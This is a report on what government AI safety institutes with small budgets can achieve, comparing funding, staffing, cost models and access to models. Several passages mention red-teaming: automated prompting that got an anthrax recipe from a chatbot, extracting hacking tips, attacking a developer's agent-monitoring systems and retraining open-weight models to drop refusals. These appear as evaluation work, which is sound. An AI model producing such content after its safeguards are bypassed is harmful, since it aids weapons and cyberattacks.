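# What a Government AI Safety Institute with a Small Budget Can Realistically Accomplish

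## What AI safety institutes are and how their budgets and staff compare

An AI safety institute is a technical body inside a government that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence. Its staff test AI models for dangerous abilities, conduct or fund research on making models safer, and share what they learn with ministers, companies and the public. Almost none of these institutes can make or enforce rules. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. About a dozen governments now have one, though some don't have "safety" in their names.

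AI safety institutes differ in size by an order of magnitude. Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) has more than a hundred technical staff and about £66 million a year, or US$88 million. The Canadian AI Safety Institute started with C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. Most institutes are closer in size to Canada's than to Britain's. In this report, "small institute" means one with roughly US$5 million to US$30 million a year. Whether that is enough to do anything useful depends partly on what the money has to cover, which is hard to tell from published budgets.

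### Bletchley, and the case for an institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of three leading AI companies in Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He recalled in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, that they told him AI's abilities were growing faster than even they had expected, with consequences for government, jobs and national security. By mid-2023 his government had a taskforce on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. In November he announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

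The summit also produced the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories worried about the misuse of frontier models for disinformation, breaches of computer security and making biological weapons, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the Canadian minister in charge of AI. Governments had few people who could judge how real these risks were, while the companies had many. But the companies also had an obvious interest in the answer, and Sunak says they "can't be left to mark their own homework".

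*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives one reason to build an institute when a government could pass a law instead. It contrasts two ways of governing a technology whose course nobody can predict. A government can pick an outcome in advance and steer towards it, which risks guarding against the wrong dangers, or it can first gather as much information as possible and act later, which risks acting too late. CFG recommends that governments start with information and keep the ability to switch quickly once they know more. It sees institutes as the state capacity that makes the switch possible. That is a reasonable defence of an institute without powers, provided somebody else in government is ready to act on what it finds.

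In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), cites the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a precedent. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state lacked the means to enforce them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example is a good argument for having expertise inside the state and for starting small, but it fits the UK institute less well because the inspectors had laws to enforce and the institute's researchers do not.

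### What the institutes do, and what they cannot do

The usual description of AI safety institutes comes from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a policy brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its "first wave" consists of the institutes of Japan, the UK and the US. All three are technical government institutions responsible for the safety of advanced AI rather than all of their country's work on AI, and none has regulatory powers.

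Their work centres on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation might test whether a model can help a novice plan a cyberattack or obtain a pathogen. The Star's reporter watched four of the UK institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, but the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts and eventually got a full recipe. When the team breaks a company's safeguards, it reports the weakness to the company.

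IAPS groups the institutes' activities, which center on evaluations, into three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Research is mostly empirical and tied to particular problems, especially in the UK and the US. It includes testing methods, more basic work on AI safety, and efforts to build up the field. Standards work is more prescriptive. An institute publishes guidelines and protocols to try to change what companies and public bodies do. In its cooperation work, an institute acts as a go-between for companies and government at home, and for governments with each other. Ten jurisdictions now belong to an international network of institutes, which they launched in San Francisco in November 2024.

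Not every institute tries to do all of this. CFG's 2024 table lists research, standard setting and international coordination as the main roles of the UK and US institutes. It lists only research and development for Japan, Singapore and France, although Japan's listed activities also include work on standards and international coordination. A small institute that took on everything the UK institute does would have far fewer people for each task.

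An institute without regulatory powers cannot demand a copy of a model, delay its release or make a developer fix a fault. It depends on agreements that companies are free to refuse. The Star reports that the UK institute, despite its large budget, gets no information about how companies train and build their leading models. But CFG suggests that a body that enforces the law may find it harder to win AI companies' trust, which an institute needs if it relies on them to show it unreleased models.

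That kind of trust also creates a problem. One criticism IAPS lists of the first wave of institutes is that their closeness to industry, while productive, might affect their impartiality. The UK institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The sale dealt with his own conflict of interest, but any institute without legal powers will still depend on companies' goodwill.

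IAPS also reports that some analysts think the institutes specialise too narrowly and neglect matters such as fairness, bias or national competitiveness. Others think they duplicate existing bodies, especially those that write technical standards. Duplication is the more serious complaint for a small institute, because a second standards body with a handful of staff is hard to justify. A narrow remit is easier to defend, since it is one of the few ways to make a small budget go far. The US and Canada can at least partly answer the complaint about duplication, because the US put its institute inside its standards agency and Canada built its own largely out of existing research bodies.

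### New names

Both of the original institutes have changed their names, the American one twice. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reports that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a statement to the UK Parliament, he said the new name better described what the team had always done. He said its work focused on serious risks with security implications, not on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

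The American change was larger. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The personal blog hey.paris, whose author thinks this gutted the institute, quotes Lutnick complaining that national security had been used as cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the task of testing for national security risks and gained a new one, guarding against "burdensome" regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

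The US government renamed its centre a second time after changing its official term for AI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. An opinion piece, Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), links the change to an executive order of September 2026. The centre's page, hosted by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre's 2025 name and the Canadian institute's name are both abbreviated to CAISI, so readers of documents from 2025 and 2026 need to check which country is meant. The terms "the US centre"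 and "the Canadian institute" avoid this ambiguity.

### Canada: a small office and two research streams

The Canadian government created its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. A dedicated office in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department, coordinates policy and deals with other countries' institutes. The institute has no separate laboratory, and its research happens outside the office in two streams.

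In the first, outside researchers choose the questions. The department funds the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) through a contribution agreement, and CIFAR funds Canadian and foreign experts. In June 2025, CIFAR announced ten "Catalyst" grants for risky projects with large potential benefits, on subjects such as misinformation and the alignment of models with human values. Two longer collaborations, called "Solution Networks", followed in November 2025. One deals with AI-generated material in the courts, and the other with models that are biased against speakers of minority dialects.

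The government directs the second stream itself, through a memorandum of understanding with the National Research Council, the federal research agency. By the time of the department's briefing, this stream had 13 projects under way, including work on deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents and benchmarks for AI models. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute also places joint testing with other countries' institutes in this stream, along with guidance for developers and the public.

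Canada's institute covers a wide range of subjects for a budget of about C$10 million a year. Its stated goals cover impersonation and fraud as well as systems that might be dangerous or might hinder human oversight. The UK institute concentrates on a narrower set of severe risks, with several times the staff budget of almost any other institute.

One figure in circulation for CIFAR's share of the C$50 million is C$27 million, but the department's briefing has no breakdown that would confirm it. If it is right, C$23 million remains for the government office, the National Research Council's projects and all international work, or less than C$5 million a year.

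Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 includes a further C$50 million for the institute, according to McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. McLauchlan does not state how many years the money covers, and the annual budget depends heavily on this. Added to the original allocation while that lasts, it would give the institute about C$20 million (US$14 million) a year if spread over five years, or C$35 million (about US$25 million) a year if spread over two. Canada's institute would still be small in either case, though at the higher figure it could look quite different from the current one.

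The "national AI institutes" in McLauchlan's headline are Mila in Montréal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto, which are research centres with their own budgets and purposes. Canada's AI safety institute draws on their researchers, but their money should not be counted in its budget.

### The United Kingdom: several totals for one institute

The AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million per financial year. This is the best single figure for comparison, but the web page is undated and still names a host department that the government has since broken up. As a rough check, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2026), allotted the institute £60 million for research and development in its 2026–27 spending plans, £9 million (13%) less than in the previous year's final budget. The institute's figure falls between this allotment and the previous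 year's £69 million. DSIT attributes the fall to the government's multi-year spending settlement and labels its spending table as background information, not a firm commitment.

Press reports give much larger figures. The Star's article of May 2026 reports £360 million (about US$480 million) of government funding for the institute but does not say what period it covers. At £66 million a year, that would be about five and a half years of funding. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to US$161 million.

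The two sums total £480 million, but that figure is misleading without the years it covers. HM Treasury presented the £120 million as a single sum with no timetable. It would raise the annual budget by £30 million, or nearly half, if spread over four years, and would almost double it if spread over two. Either way, it more than reverses the cut in the 2026–27 plans. The same announcement includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute's funding.

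DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports that the institute grew to more than 100 technical staff, and Narayan gave a similar figure in October. The Star's "roughly 100 employees" probably refers to the same group. The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total headcount must be higher.

In July 2026 the prime minister dissolved DSIT and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The same reform created an "AI Taskforce" to drive the government's overall AI strategy. It is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, despite the shared name.

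### The United States: a small budget in a large agency

The US centre is a small institute by the definition used here. CFG's table lists its 2024/25 budget as US$10 million. In May 2026 The Star reported that it would receive about US$10 million that year. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026), NIST's budget and programme directors, used US$11.0 million as the starting point for their 2027 plans. Funding therefore stayed nearly flat for three years, while the president and the centre's name changed and AI models became much more capable.

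The administration asked Congress for US$28.0 million for the centre for 2027, an increase of US$17 million. According to Gates and Szakal, the extra money would pay for the centre to lead US testing of commercial AI systems, including for threats from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons, to analyse the most advanced Chinese models, and to track AI progress. The request was still before Congress in June 2026. By then the House had marked up US$725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole, close to the US$729.2 million requested, but the slides do not include a separate House figure for the centre.

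Even with the full US$28 million, the centre would still be a small institute, with about a third of the UK institute's annual budget. Unlike Canada's institute, it belongs to an agency with more than US$800 million a year for laboratories, and it operates in the country where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. The government has also made it industry's main point of contact for testing.

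### Ten bodies side by side

Less public information is available about the other institutes. CFG's researchers read documents and interviewed institute staff and outside experts, but still marked the funding of both the Japanese and the French bodies as "unclear" in 2024. Singapore used an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre, which had received S$50 million in 2022, two years before the country joined the other institutes. CFG could not establish how much of that money was left by 2024. Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025 with A$29.9 million, according to hey.paris, and opened it in 2026.

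In 2024, France had an evaluation centre run by the computer science institute Inria and the metrology laboratory LNE. In January 2025, the government brought these and other state bodies together in a national institute, INESIA, without creating a new legal entity. South Korea launched its institute in November 2024 within a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. India announced a "hub and spoke" arrangement in January 2025, in which partner institutions do the research.

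The table gives annual figures where they exist and otherwise gives a total, labeled as such. Dollar amounts are rounded conversions. A dash means that none of the documents cited in this section contains the figure, though the government may have published it elsewhere.

| Body | Founded | Host | Budget | Staff | Legal powers | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | About C$10m a year (US$7m) from the first C$50m; another C$50m announced June 2026 | — | None | Research grants, government research projects, joint tests |
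| UK | November 2023 | Cabinet Office (move announced July 2026) | £66m a year (US$88m); another £120m announced October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff (July 2026) | None | Tests of frontier models, research papers, open-source testing software |
| US | November 2023 | NIST | US$11m a year (2026); US$28m requested for 2027 | — | None | Assessments of American and Chinese models, voluntary guidelines |
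| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | "Unclear" (CFG, 2024) | — | None | Methods for evaluation, work on standards |
| Singapore | June 2022, as the Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50m (US$37m) in total, 2022 | — | None | Testing, research on safe model design and on labelling AI content |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9m (US$19m) in total, 2025 | — | None | Risk assessment and testing (planned) |
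| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | — | — | None | Testing and research |
| France | July 2024 (evaluation centre); January 2025 (INESIA) | Inria, LNE and other state bodies | "Unclear" (CFG, 2024) | — | None | New evaluations and testing infrastructure |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | — | — | None | Research by partner institutions |
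| EU AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | €46.5m (US$50m) to set up, 2024 | — | Enforces the EU's AI Act | Codes of practice, enforcement, evaluations |

The table gives a staff figure for only one of the ten bodies, the UK's, and that figure leaves out part of its workforce. This makes the bodies hard to compare, because an institute's output depends on how many people it has who can build and run a test, more than on any other single number.

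### Reading the budgets

The UK institute's annual budget is about eight times the US centre's. The Star's article compares £360 million (US$480 million) for the UK institute with about US$10 million for the US centre, a ratio of 48 to one, but the UK figure covers several years and the US figure covers one. If Congress granted the 2027 request in full, the annual ratio would fall to about three to one, before counting Britain's new £120 million.

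Canada's annual budget is about a twelfth of the UK institute's. It also looks larger if its multi-year total of C$50 million (about US$36 million) is compared with the UK's annual US$88 million, which makes it seem about two-fifths the size. Australia's A$29.9 million is even harder to compare because the period it covers is unclear. Spent in one year, it would fund an institute larger than Canada's is now, but over four years it would come to about US$5 million a year, at the very bottom of the small range.

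An institute also spends some of its budget on grants to outside researchers. These grants may be worthwhile, but they do not pay for testers, and a government that wants urgent advice about a new model cannot easily get it from a university team halfway through a project on dialect bias. If the C$27 million figure is right, more than half of Canada's original allocation goes to grants. The UK institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding, about a quarter of one year's budget, but it also has a large technical staff.

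Other resources don't appear in the budget, so the published figures make institutes look poorer than they are. The UK institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, many times its entire budget. Canada's institute can use scientists at the National Research Council, though the department's briefing has no figure for how much of their time the C$50 million covers. The US centre works with NIST's other staff on guidelines and standards.

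Help of this kind depends on the host agency's own funding. The 2027 budget request would add US$17 million to the US centre but cut about US$115 million from NIST's laboratory programmes, compared with 2026. NIST plans to protect its work on AI, cybersecurity and measurement, so the cuts might spare the centre's closest colleagues. Still, a small institute that borrows much of its expertise can lose capacity even in a year when its own budget grows.

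The EU AI Office distorts comparisons for a different reason. It belongs to the international network and often appears in lists of safety institutes, and its set-up budget of €46.5 million is several times Canada's annual one. But CFG argues that it is not a safety institute. The Commission created it with the AI Act in mind and gave it an institute's duties later, and it has the widest remit of the bodies CFG examined. It must write codes of practice, enforce the law and promote innovation out of the same funds, which the Commission had moved from existing budgets. More than 104 days after its launch, it still had neither a chief scientist nor a head for its AI safety unit. The British taskforce had hired senior researchers and published its first progress report 81 days after its own launch. The EU AI Office's budget therefore mostly reflects the cost of starting a regulator, and CFG's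 figures do not show how much of it went to testing models.

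## What a small budget buys

The simplest way to compare institutes' budgets is to work out how many people each one could employ. This can be done with a 2026 cost model of the US centre by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The model estimates what the centre would need to carry out all the tasks the Trump administration gave it in its AI Action Plan of July 2025: bringing AI experts into government, building tests and standards, monitoring new models, and sharing the results with industry and other countries. IFP wants Congress to give the centre more money, so its totals deserve some suspicion, but it shows its calculations, and anyone can apply them to another institute.

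### The cost of one employee

IFP starts with a salary of US$195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about US$350,000 a year. To the total for all staff it adds 10% for further overhead. On that larger base it then adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. For *N* employees who cost *s* dollars each:

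annual budget = *N* × *s* × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) ≈ 1.3 × *N* × *s*

Each employee needs a budget of about US$454,000, of which only about US$31,000 goes on computing. IFP uses the same rate for everyone, and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

IFP thinks the centre could do everything in the plan with US$84 million a year, which would pay for about 185 people at the flat rate. Building tests and standards would cost US$24.6 million, monitoring AI and running the tests US$13.7 million, working with industry and other governments US$10.2 million, and bringing in outside expertise US$3.5 million. The other US$32 million would cover leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing.

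IFP's smaller scenario costs US$26 million a year, enough for about 57 people. Such a centre could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, checking them for hidden backdoors, Chinese propaganda and the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It could also do basic research on how other countries adopt AI and send a small team to international standards bodies. The smaller budget would mainly reduce its work with other organisations. It could not work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or help protect American companies' AI secrets from theft. It would have little time to advise intelligence agencies on what to collect, and would play almost no part in a planned clearing house for reports of AI-enabled attacks.

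Even this version costs more than the US centre has had so far. IFP puts the centre's current budget at US$15 million a year, compared with US$11 million in NIST's own plans. IFP's figure is higher because it includes half of a two-year, US$10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

### Canada's C$10 million a year

Canada's original C$10 million a year is US$7.2 million, at about US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar. At US$454,000 per person, that would pay for 16 people if the institute spent it all in-house. But part of the money goes to CIFAR, and if the reported figure for its share is right, only C$4.6 million (US$3.3 million) a year remains, enough for about seven people. IFP allows one manager or support worker for every six to ten technical staff, so about six of the seven would do technical work.

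American federal salaries may be too high a benchmark for Ottawa. If each employee cost US$175,000, half of IFP's figure, the same money would pay for about 32 people, or 15 after CIFAR's share. Those estimates are slightly too high, because halving IFP's figure also halves the money for computing, and AI companies don't charge less in Canada. Keeping computing at US$31,000 per employee lowers the estimates to about 30 and 14. The exchange rate matters much less, since a move of five US cents changes the original 16 by about one person.

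| Canadian budget | US dollars a year | Staff at US$350,000 each | Staff at US$175,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| C$4.6m a year, after CIFAR's share | 3.3m | 7 | 15 |
| C$10m a year, all in-house | 7.2m | 16 | 32 |
| C$20m a year, if the second C$50m lasts five years | 14.4m | 32 | 63 |
| C$35m a year, if the second C$50m lasts two years | 25.2m | 55 | 111 |

The last row nearly matches IFP's smaller American scenario, but only for two years and only if none of the money went to grants. All four rows show what the money could buy, not how many people work on AI safety for the Canadian government. The two differ because the National Research Council lends scientists and the policy office runs no tests.

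### Fixed costs and the cost of each test

Some of an institute's costs stay the same however many models it tests. If it studies biological weapons or reads intelligence about foreign models, it needs secure rooms, computers approved for secret material, and staff with security clearance. It also has to build its tests. IFP expects this to take up most of the US centre's early technical work, after which the same engineers could run them. In its US$84 million scenario, building tests and standards costs nearly twice as much as running the tests and monitoring the field. IFP also assumes that finished tests will last many years without major updates. If they become outdated sooner, an institute has to pay much of the building cost again.

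Each model tested adds other costs. Evaluators have to try different scaffolds, the software and tools that let a model carry out long tasks, because a model can look much weaker than it is with the wrong ones. They also have to pay for computing and read what may be hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

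This work can go quickly once a team has developed its methods. The Star reported in May 2026 that the UK institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The expensive part was the work the team had done beforehand.

If an institute spends *F* a year on fixed costs and *c* on each model, testing *n* models costs *F*/*n* + *c* per model. A small institute can't spread *F* over as many models as a large one, and *F* may also take up most of its budget. If secure facilities, clearances and test-building cost as much as five employees, or US$2.3 million a year, they would take less than 3% of the UK institute's annual budget but about a third of Canada's original C$10 million. They would take more than two-thirds of what Canada has left after CIFAR's share, leaving enough to pay about two people to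 test models.

The figure of five employees is only an illustration, and the actual number depends heavily on what is being tested. A test for bias against speakers of a minority dialect needs no secure room. For tests that involve secrets, a small body can draw on the resources of a larger one. IFP expects the US centre to develop its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons jointly with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already have the relevant experts.

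### Cheaper models, but not cheaper tests

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do it for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to less than fivefold a year two years later.

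But safety institutes mostly want to know what the newest models can do, and running those models on benchmarks has become more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) analyzed prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that a fixed level of performance became roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, a little slower than Epoch AI's estimate, while the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

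The price of each unit of text can fall while the cost of testing a model rises, because newer models are often larger and write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price falls tenfold but a small improvement requires a hundred times as much text, the bill rises tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or gone up. For some models, running one software engineering benchmark cost thousands of dollars.

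Their data end in late 2025, so the trend at the frontier may have changed since. They also left out the newer agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to work through a long task. They considered these benchmarks close to unaffordable for independent researchers, but an institute that worries about cyberattacks needs this kind of test. One of the UK institute's tests involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours. An evaluator who cuts such a test short to save money may wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability.

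A small institute can spend very little to check many models for dangerous abilities that emerged last year. These checks are especially useful for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and which tend to reach a given level of ability some months after the leading closed models. The institute can't count on the same savings when it tests the full abilities of the newest models.

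### Pay and recruitment

Salaries and other staff costs make up about three-quarters of a budget under IFP's formula, and they don't fall 13-fold a year. The UK institute pays everyone below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (US$195,000), according to The Star, and many of its staff gave up packages worth millions at AI companies. That maximum is almost exactly the salary IFP assumes for an ordinary technical employee of the US centre, so a British budget should stretch further.

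The UK institute has still recruited from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The head of its red team, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Some staff call their time there a "tour of duty". The institute can offer them many expert colleagues and early access to unreleased models, which probably make up for some of the lost pay. A team of seven that gets models only when they are released to the public has less to offer recruits.

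The White House also likes the idea of short stays. Michael Kratsios, who heads its Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts the US centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to be able to bring them in for tours of duty, which he said "does require resources" (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026)). Short stays are harder on small teams, though. If people leave after two years on average, a team of seven has to replace three or four of them every year, and may lose its only specialist in a subject each time someone leaves.

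Hiring depends on law as well as money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House bill to put the US centre into law would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it can employ. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number. IFP thinks the centre must also pay senior researchers more than the standard federal maximum, which special hiring rules allow.

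An institute can also borrow people. US agencies can lend staff to the centre at no charge, and federal law allows temporary assignments from outside the federal government. IFP calls these arrangements piecemeal and says they would not sustain even its smaller scenario. They seem more useful for Canada, where two borrowed experts would enlarge a team of seven by more than a quarter.

Fellowships are another option. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which philanthropists and companies could pay for large fellowship programmes at NIST. This seems harmless for most of NIST's work, but taking money from AI companies would be an obvious conflict of interest for a centre that tests their products.

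Few small institutes publish staff numbers, so it is hard to tell how well they have recruited. Canada has partly avoided the difficulty of recruiting by paying people who already have jobs. Its first ten research grants were worth C$100,000 each, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. Together they cost about as much as one and a half employees would under IFP's formula. One grant went to a project led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI whom a civil service salary would probably not attract.

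### What non-profit evaluators spend

A budget the size of Canada's can support serious technical work if it all goes to one team. METR, an American non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own, spent US$8.2 million in 2024, a little more than Canada's US$7.2 million a year. METR's revenue was US$13.6 million, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

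METR has grown since then. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from leading PhD programmes, giving permanent jobs to some of its best contractors, and recruiting an experienced chief operating officer. In the first half of 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

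The comparison with METR is somewhat unfair to governments. METR doesn't have to brief ministers or send delegations to meetings of the international network. Although it accepts no funding from AI companies, it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units of text in which companies charge for their models, so its accounts understate what the work costs. An institute that had to pay full price would get less for the same money.

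Donors now give some non-profits more than many governments give their institutes. Epoch AI mainly measures AI progress and does less safety testing than METR. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a US$22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not how many years it covers. In July the same funder gave Epoch AI US$600,000 for computing alone. Applied to Canada's entire original budget, IFP's formula would allot about US$490,000 a year to computing.

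Small institutes could buy work from these organisations. The European AI Office already pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that humans lose control of an AI system. Such a contract gives a government a working team without years of recruitment, though the government still needs someone on its own staff who can judge the work. It also can't easily outsource questions that depend on secret intelligence.

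### Spending more, or doing less

Kate Chaney, an independent Australian MP, wants her country to spend up to A$100 million a year on its institute. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she writes that the current A$30 million has to last four years. That is A$7.5 million (about US$4.8 million) a year, which would pay for ten or eleven people at IFP's American rates.

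Chaney argues that a stronger institute would give Australia a say in global standards, attract a testing industry, and help regulators avoid rules so cautious that they block useful technology. She points out that the UK institute gets 16 times as much money and says this is why it gets early access to new models. One was Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find security flaws worried governments in April 2026.

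The link between money and access is plausible but weaker than Chaney suggests. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing. Some American agencies had it too, but the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still didn't have it weeks after its release, according to IFP. So nationality and relationships matter as well as budgets. Chaney's doubt that an underfunded institute could have done much with the model is better supported. The UK institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, which would be very hard for a team of ten with other duties.

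Obernolte's bill would authorise US$20 million a year for the US centre from 2027 to 2032. In June 2026 he called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for US$100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. A month later he told Kratsios that the right figure was probably "closer to $100 million a year". The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the increase, and its Republican chairman also favoured more than US$20 million.

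But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still provide the money. By November it had not settled the 2027 budget, and the stopgap law that keeps the government running expires on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

IFP's US$84 million figure gives Obernolte's round number some support, since it at least comes from a list of tasks. IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend US$850 million a year to match the UK institute's share of total government spending. This comparison is a less persuasive guide to what the US centre needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. For the same reason, a small country can't expect a proportionately small institute to be enough.

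Small bodies can respond by choosing fewer subjects. Even IFP's ambitious plan assigns few staff to measuring models' general abilities, because the companies already do that well, and keeps its estimates for work on backdoors and adversarial attacks low, because much of that research can happen outside government. A team of seven has a much stronger reason to be selective, since each new field adds fixed costs. If it covers cyberattacks, pathogens, fraud and bias, it may never finish a good test for any of them, whereas one good test that larger institutes lack would give it something to trade.

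A specialised institute may not be able to help when a minister needs urgent advice about a new model outside its area. The minister may then have to rely on another country's findings, which may not be available. The UK institute, for example, keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

Specialising seems right for an institute with Canada's original budget. The case for more money is strongest when an institute's budget barely covers its fixed costs, because nearly all of any increase can go into testing. An extra US$7 million a year would do far more for Canada's institute than for Britain's, if Canada's could find people to hire.

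### Four questions for each activity

An institute that can't do everything has to compare very different kinds of work, such as testing a model, funding a university group and drafting a standard. Four questions make the comparison easier:

- What does the activity cost in money and staff, including the fixed costs of starting it?
- Whose cooperation does it need, and can they refuse?
- What has it produced?
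- What shows that the result would not have happened anyway?

The last question is how much of a result exists only because of the institute, which is called additionality. This matters because AI companies, universities, non-profits and larger institutes all work on the same problems. If an institute reports a flaw that a company's own team would have found the next day, the flaw is found only one day sooner. An activity's leverage is its additional effect per dollar and per staff member, so a cheap activity can have high leverage even if its effect is modest.

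There is better evidence of what the UK institute's work on Mythos required and produced than of what it changed. The work took some days of an expert team's time, on top of years of preparation, and needed Anthropic's consent. It produced findings that security experts cited widely. The citations show that people noticed the findings, but to show that the work made a difference, someone would have to find a bank or ministry that protected itself differently because of them and would not have learned the same thing from Anthropic or an American agency.

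## How institutes get access to models

The UK institute could test Mythos in April 2026 only because Anthropic let it. Any institute without the legal power to require access also needs the developer's permission to test a closed model, and what it can find out depends on how much the developer lets it see.

### From the public chatbot to the training records

An evaluator can use a public model as any paying customer does, through a chatbot or a programming interface. If the evaluator gets a working recipe for a weapon this way, the danger is real, because other users could do the same. A refusal is much weaker evidence of safety, since the model may still be able to produce the recipe. The UK team that extracted the anthrax recipe needed thousands of automated prompts. Public access also comes too late to affect the release. The developer can change the model between tests, so another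 team may be unable to repeat the result.

An open-weight model gives an evaluator more freedom. The evaluator can run it on its own computers without asking the developer's permission or letting it see the tests. The model also stays the same, which makes results repeatable. With a little retraining, the evaluator can stop the model refusing requests, as an attacker might, and get a closer measure of its capabilities. The US centre has assessed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST. Such tests give a government no direct information about closed models, which are usually more capable. They also come after the weights have spread, when the developer can't recall the downloaded copies or fix them as quickly as it could fix a chatbot it runs itself.

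Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its public release. The tests may be the same as for a public model, but the developer can still fix a fault or delay the launch. The Star quotes the head of the UK institute's red team as saying that companies try to fix the weaknesses his team finds and then report back. Testing time is usually short, though, and thousands of users may find something dangerous in a year that a team missed in a few days. The developer may also change the model or its safeguards after the test and release a version no outsider has examined.

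Some developers also supply a version with safeguards switched off, so evaluators don't mistake a refusal for an inability. Testing this version is the best way to estimate what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. It doesn't measure the ordinary product's risk, which depends on how well the safeguards hold.

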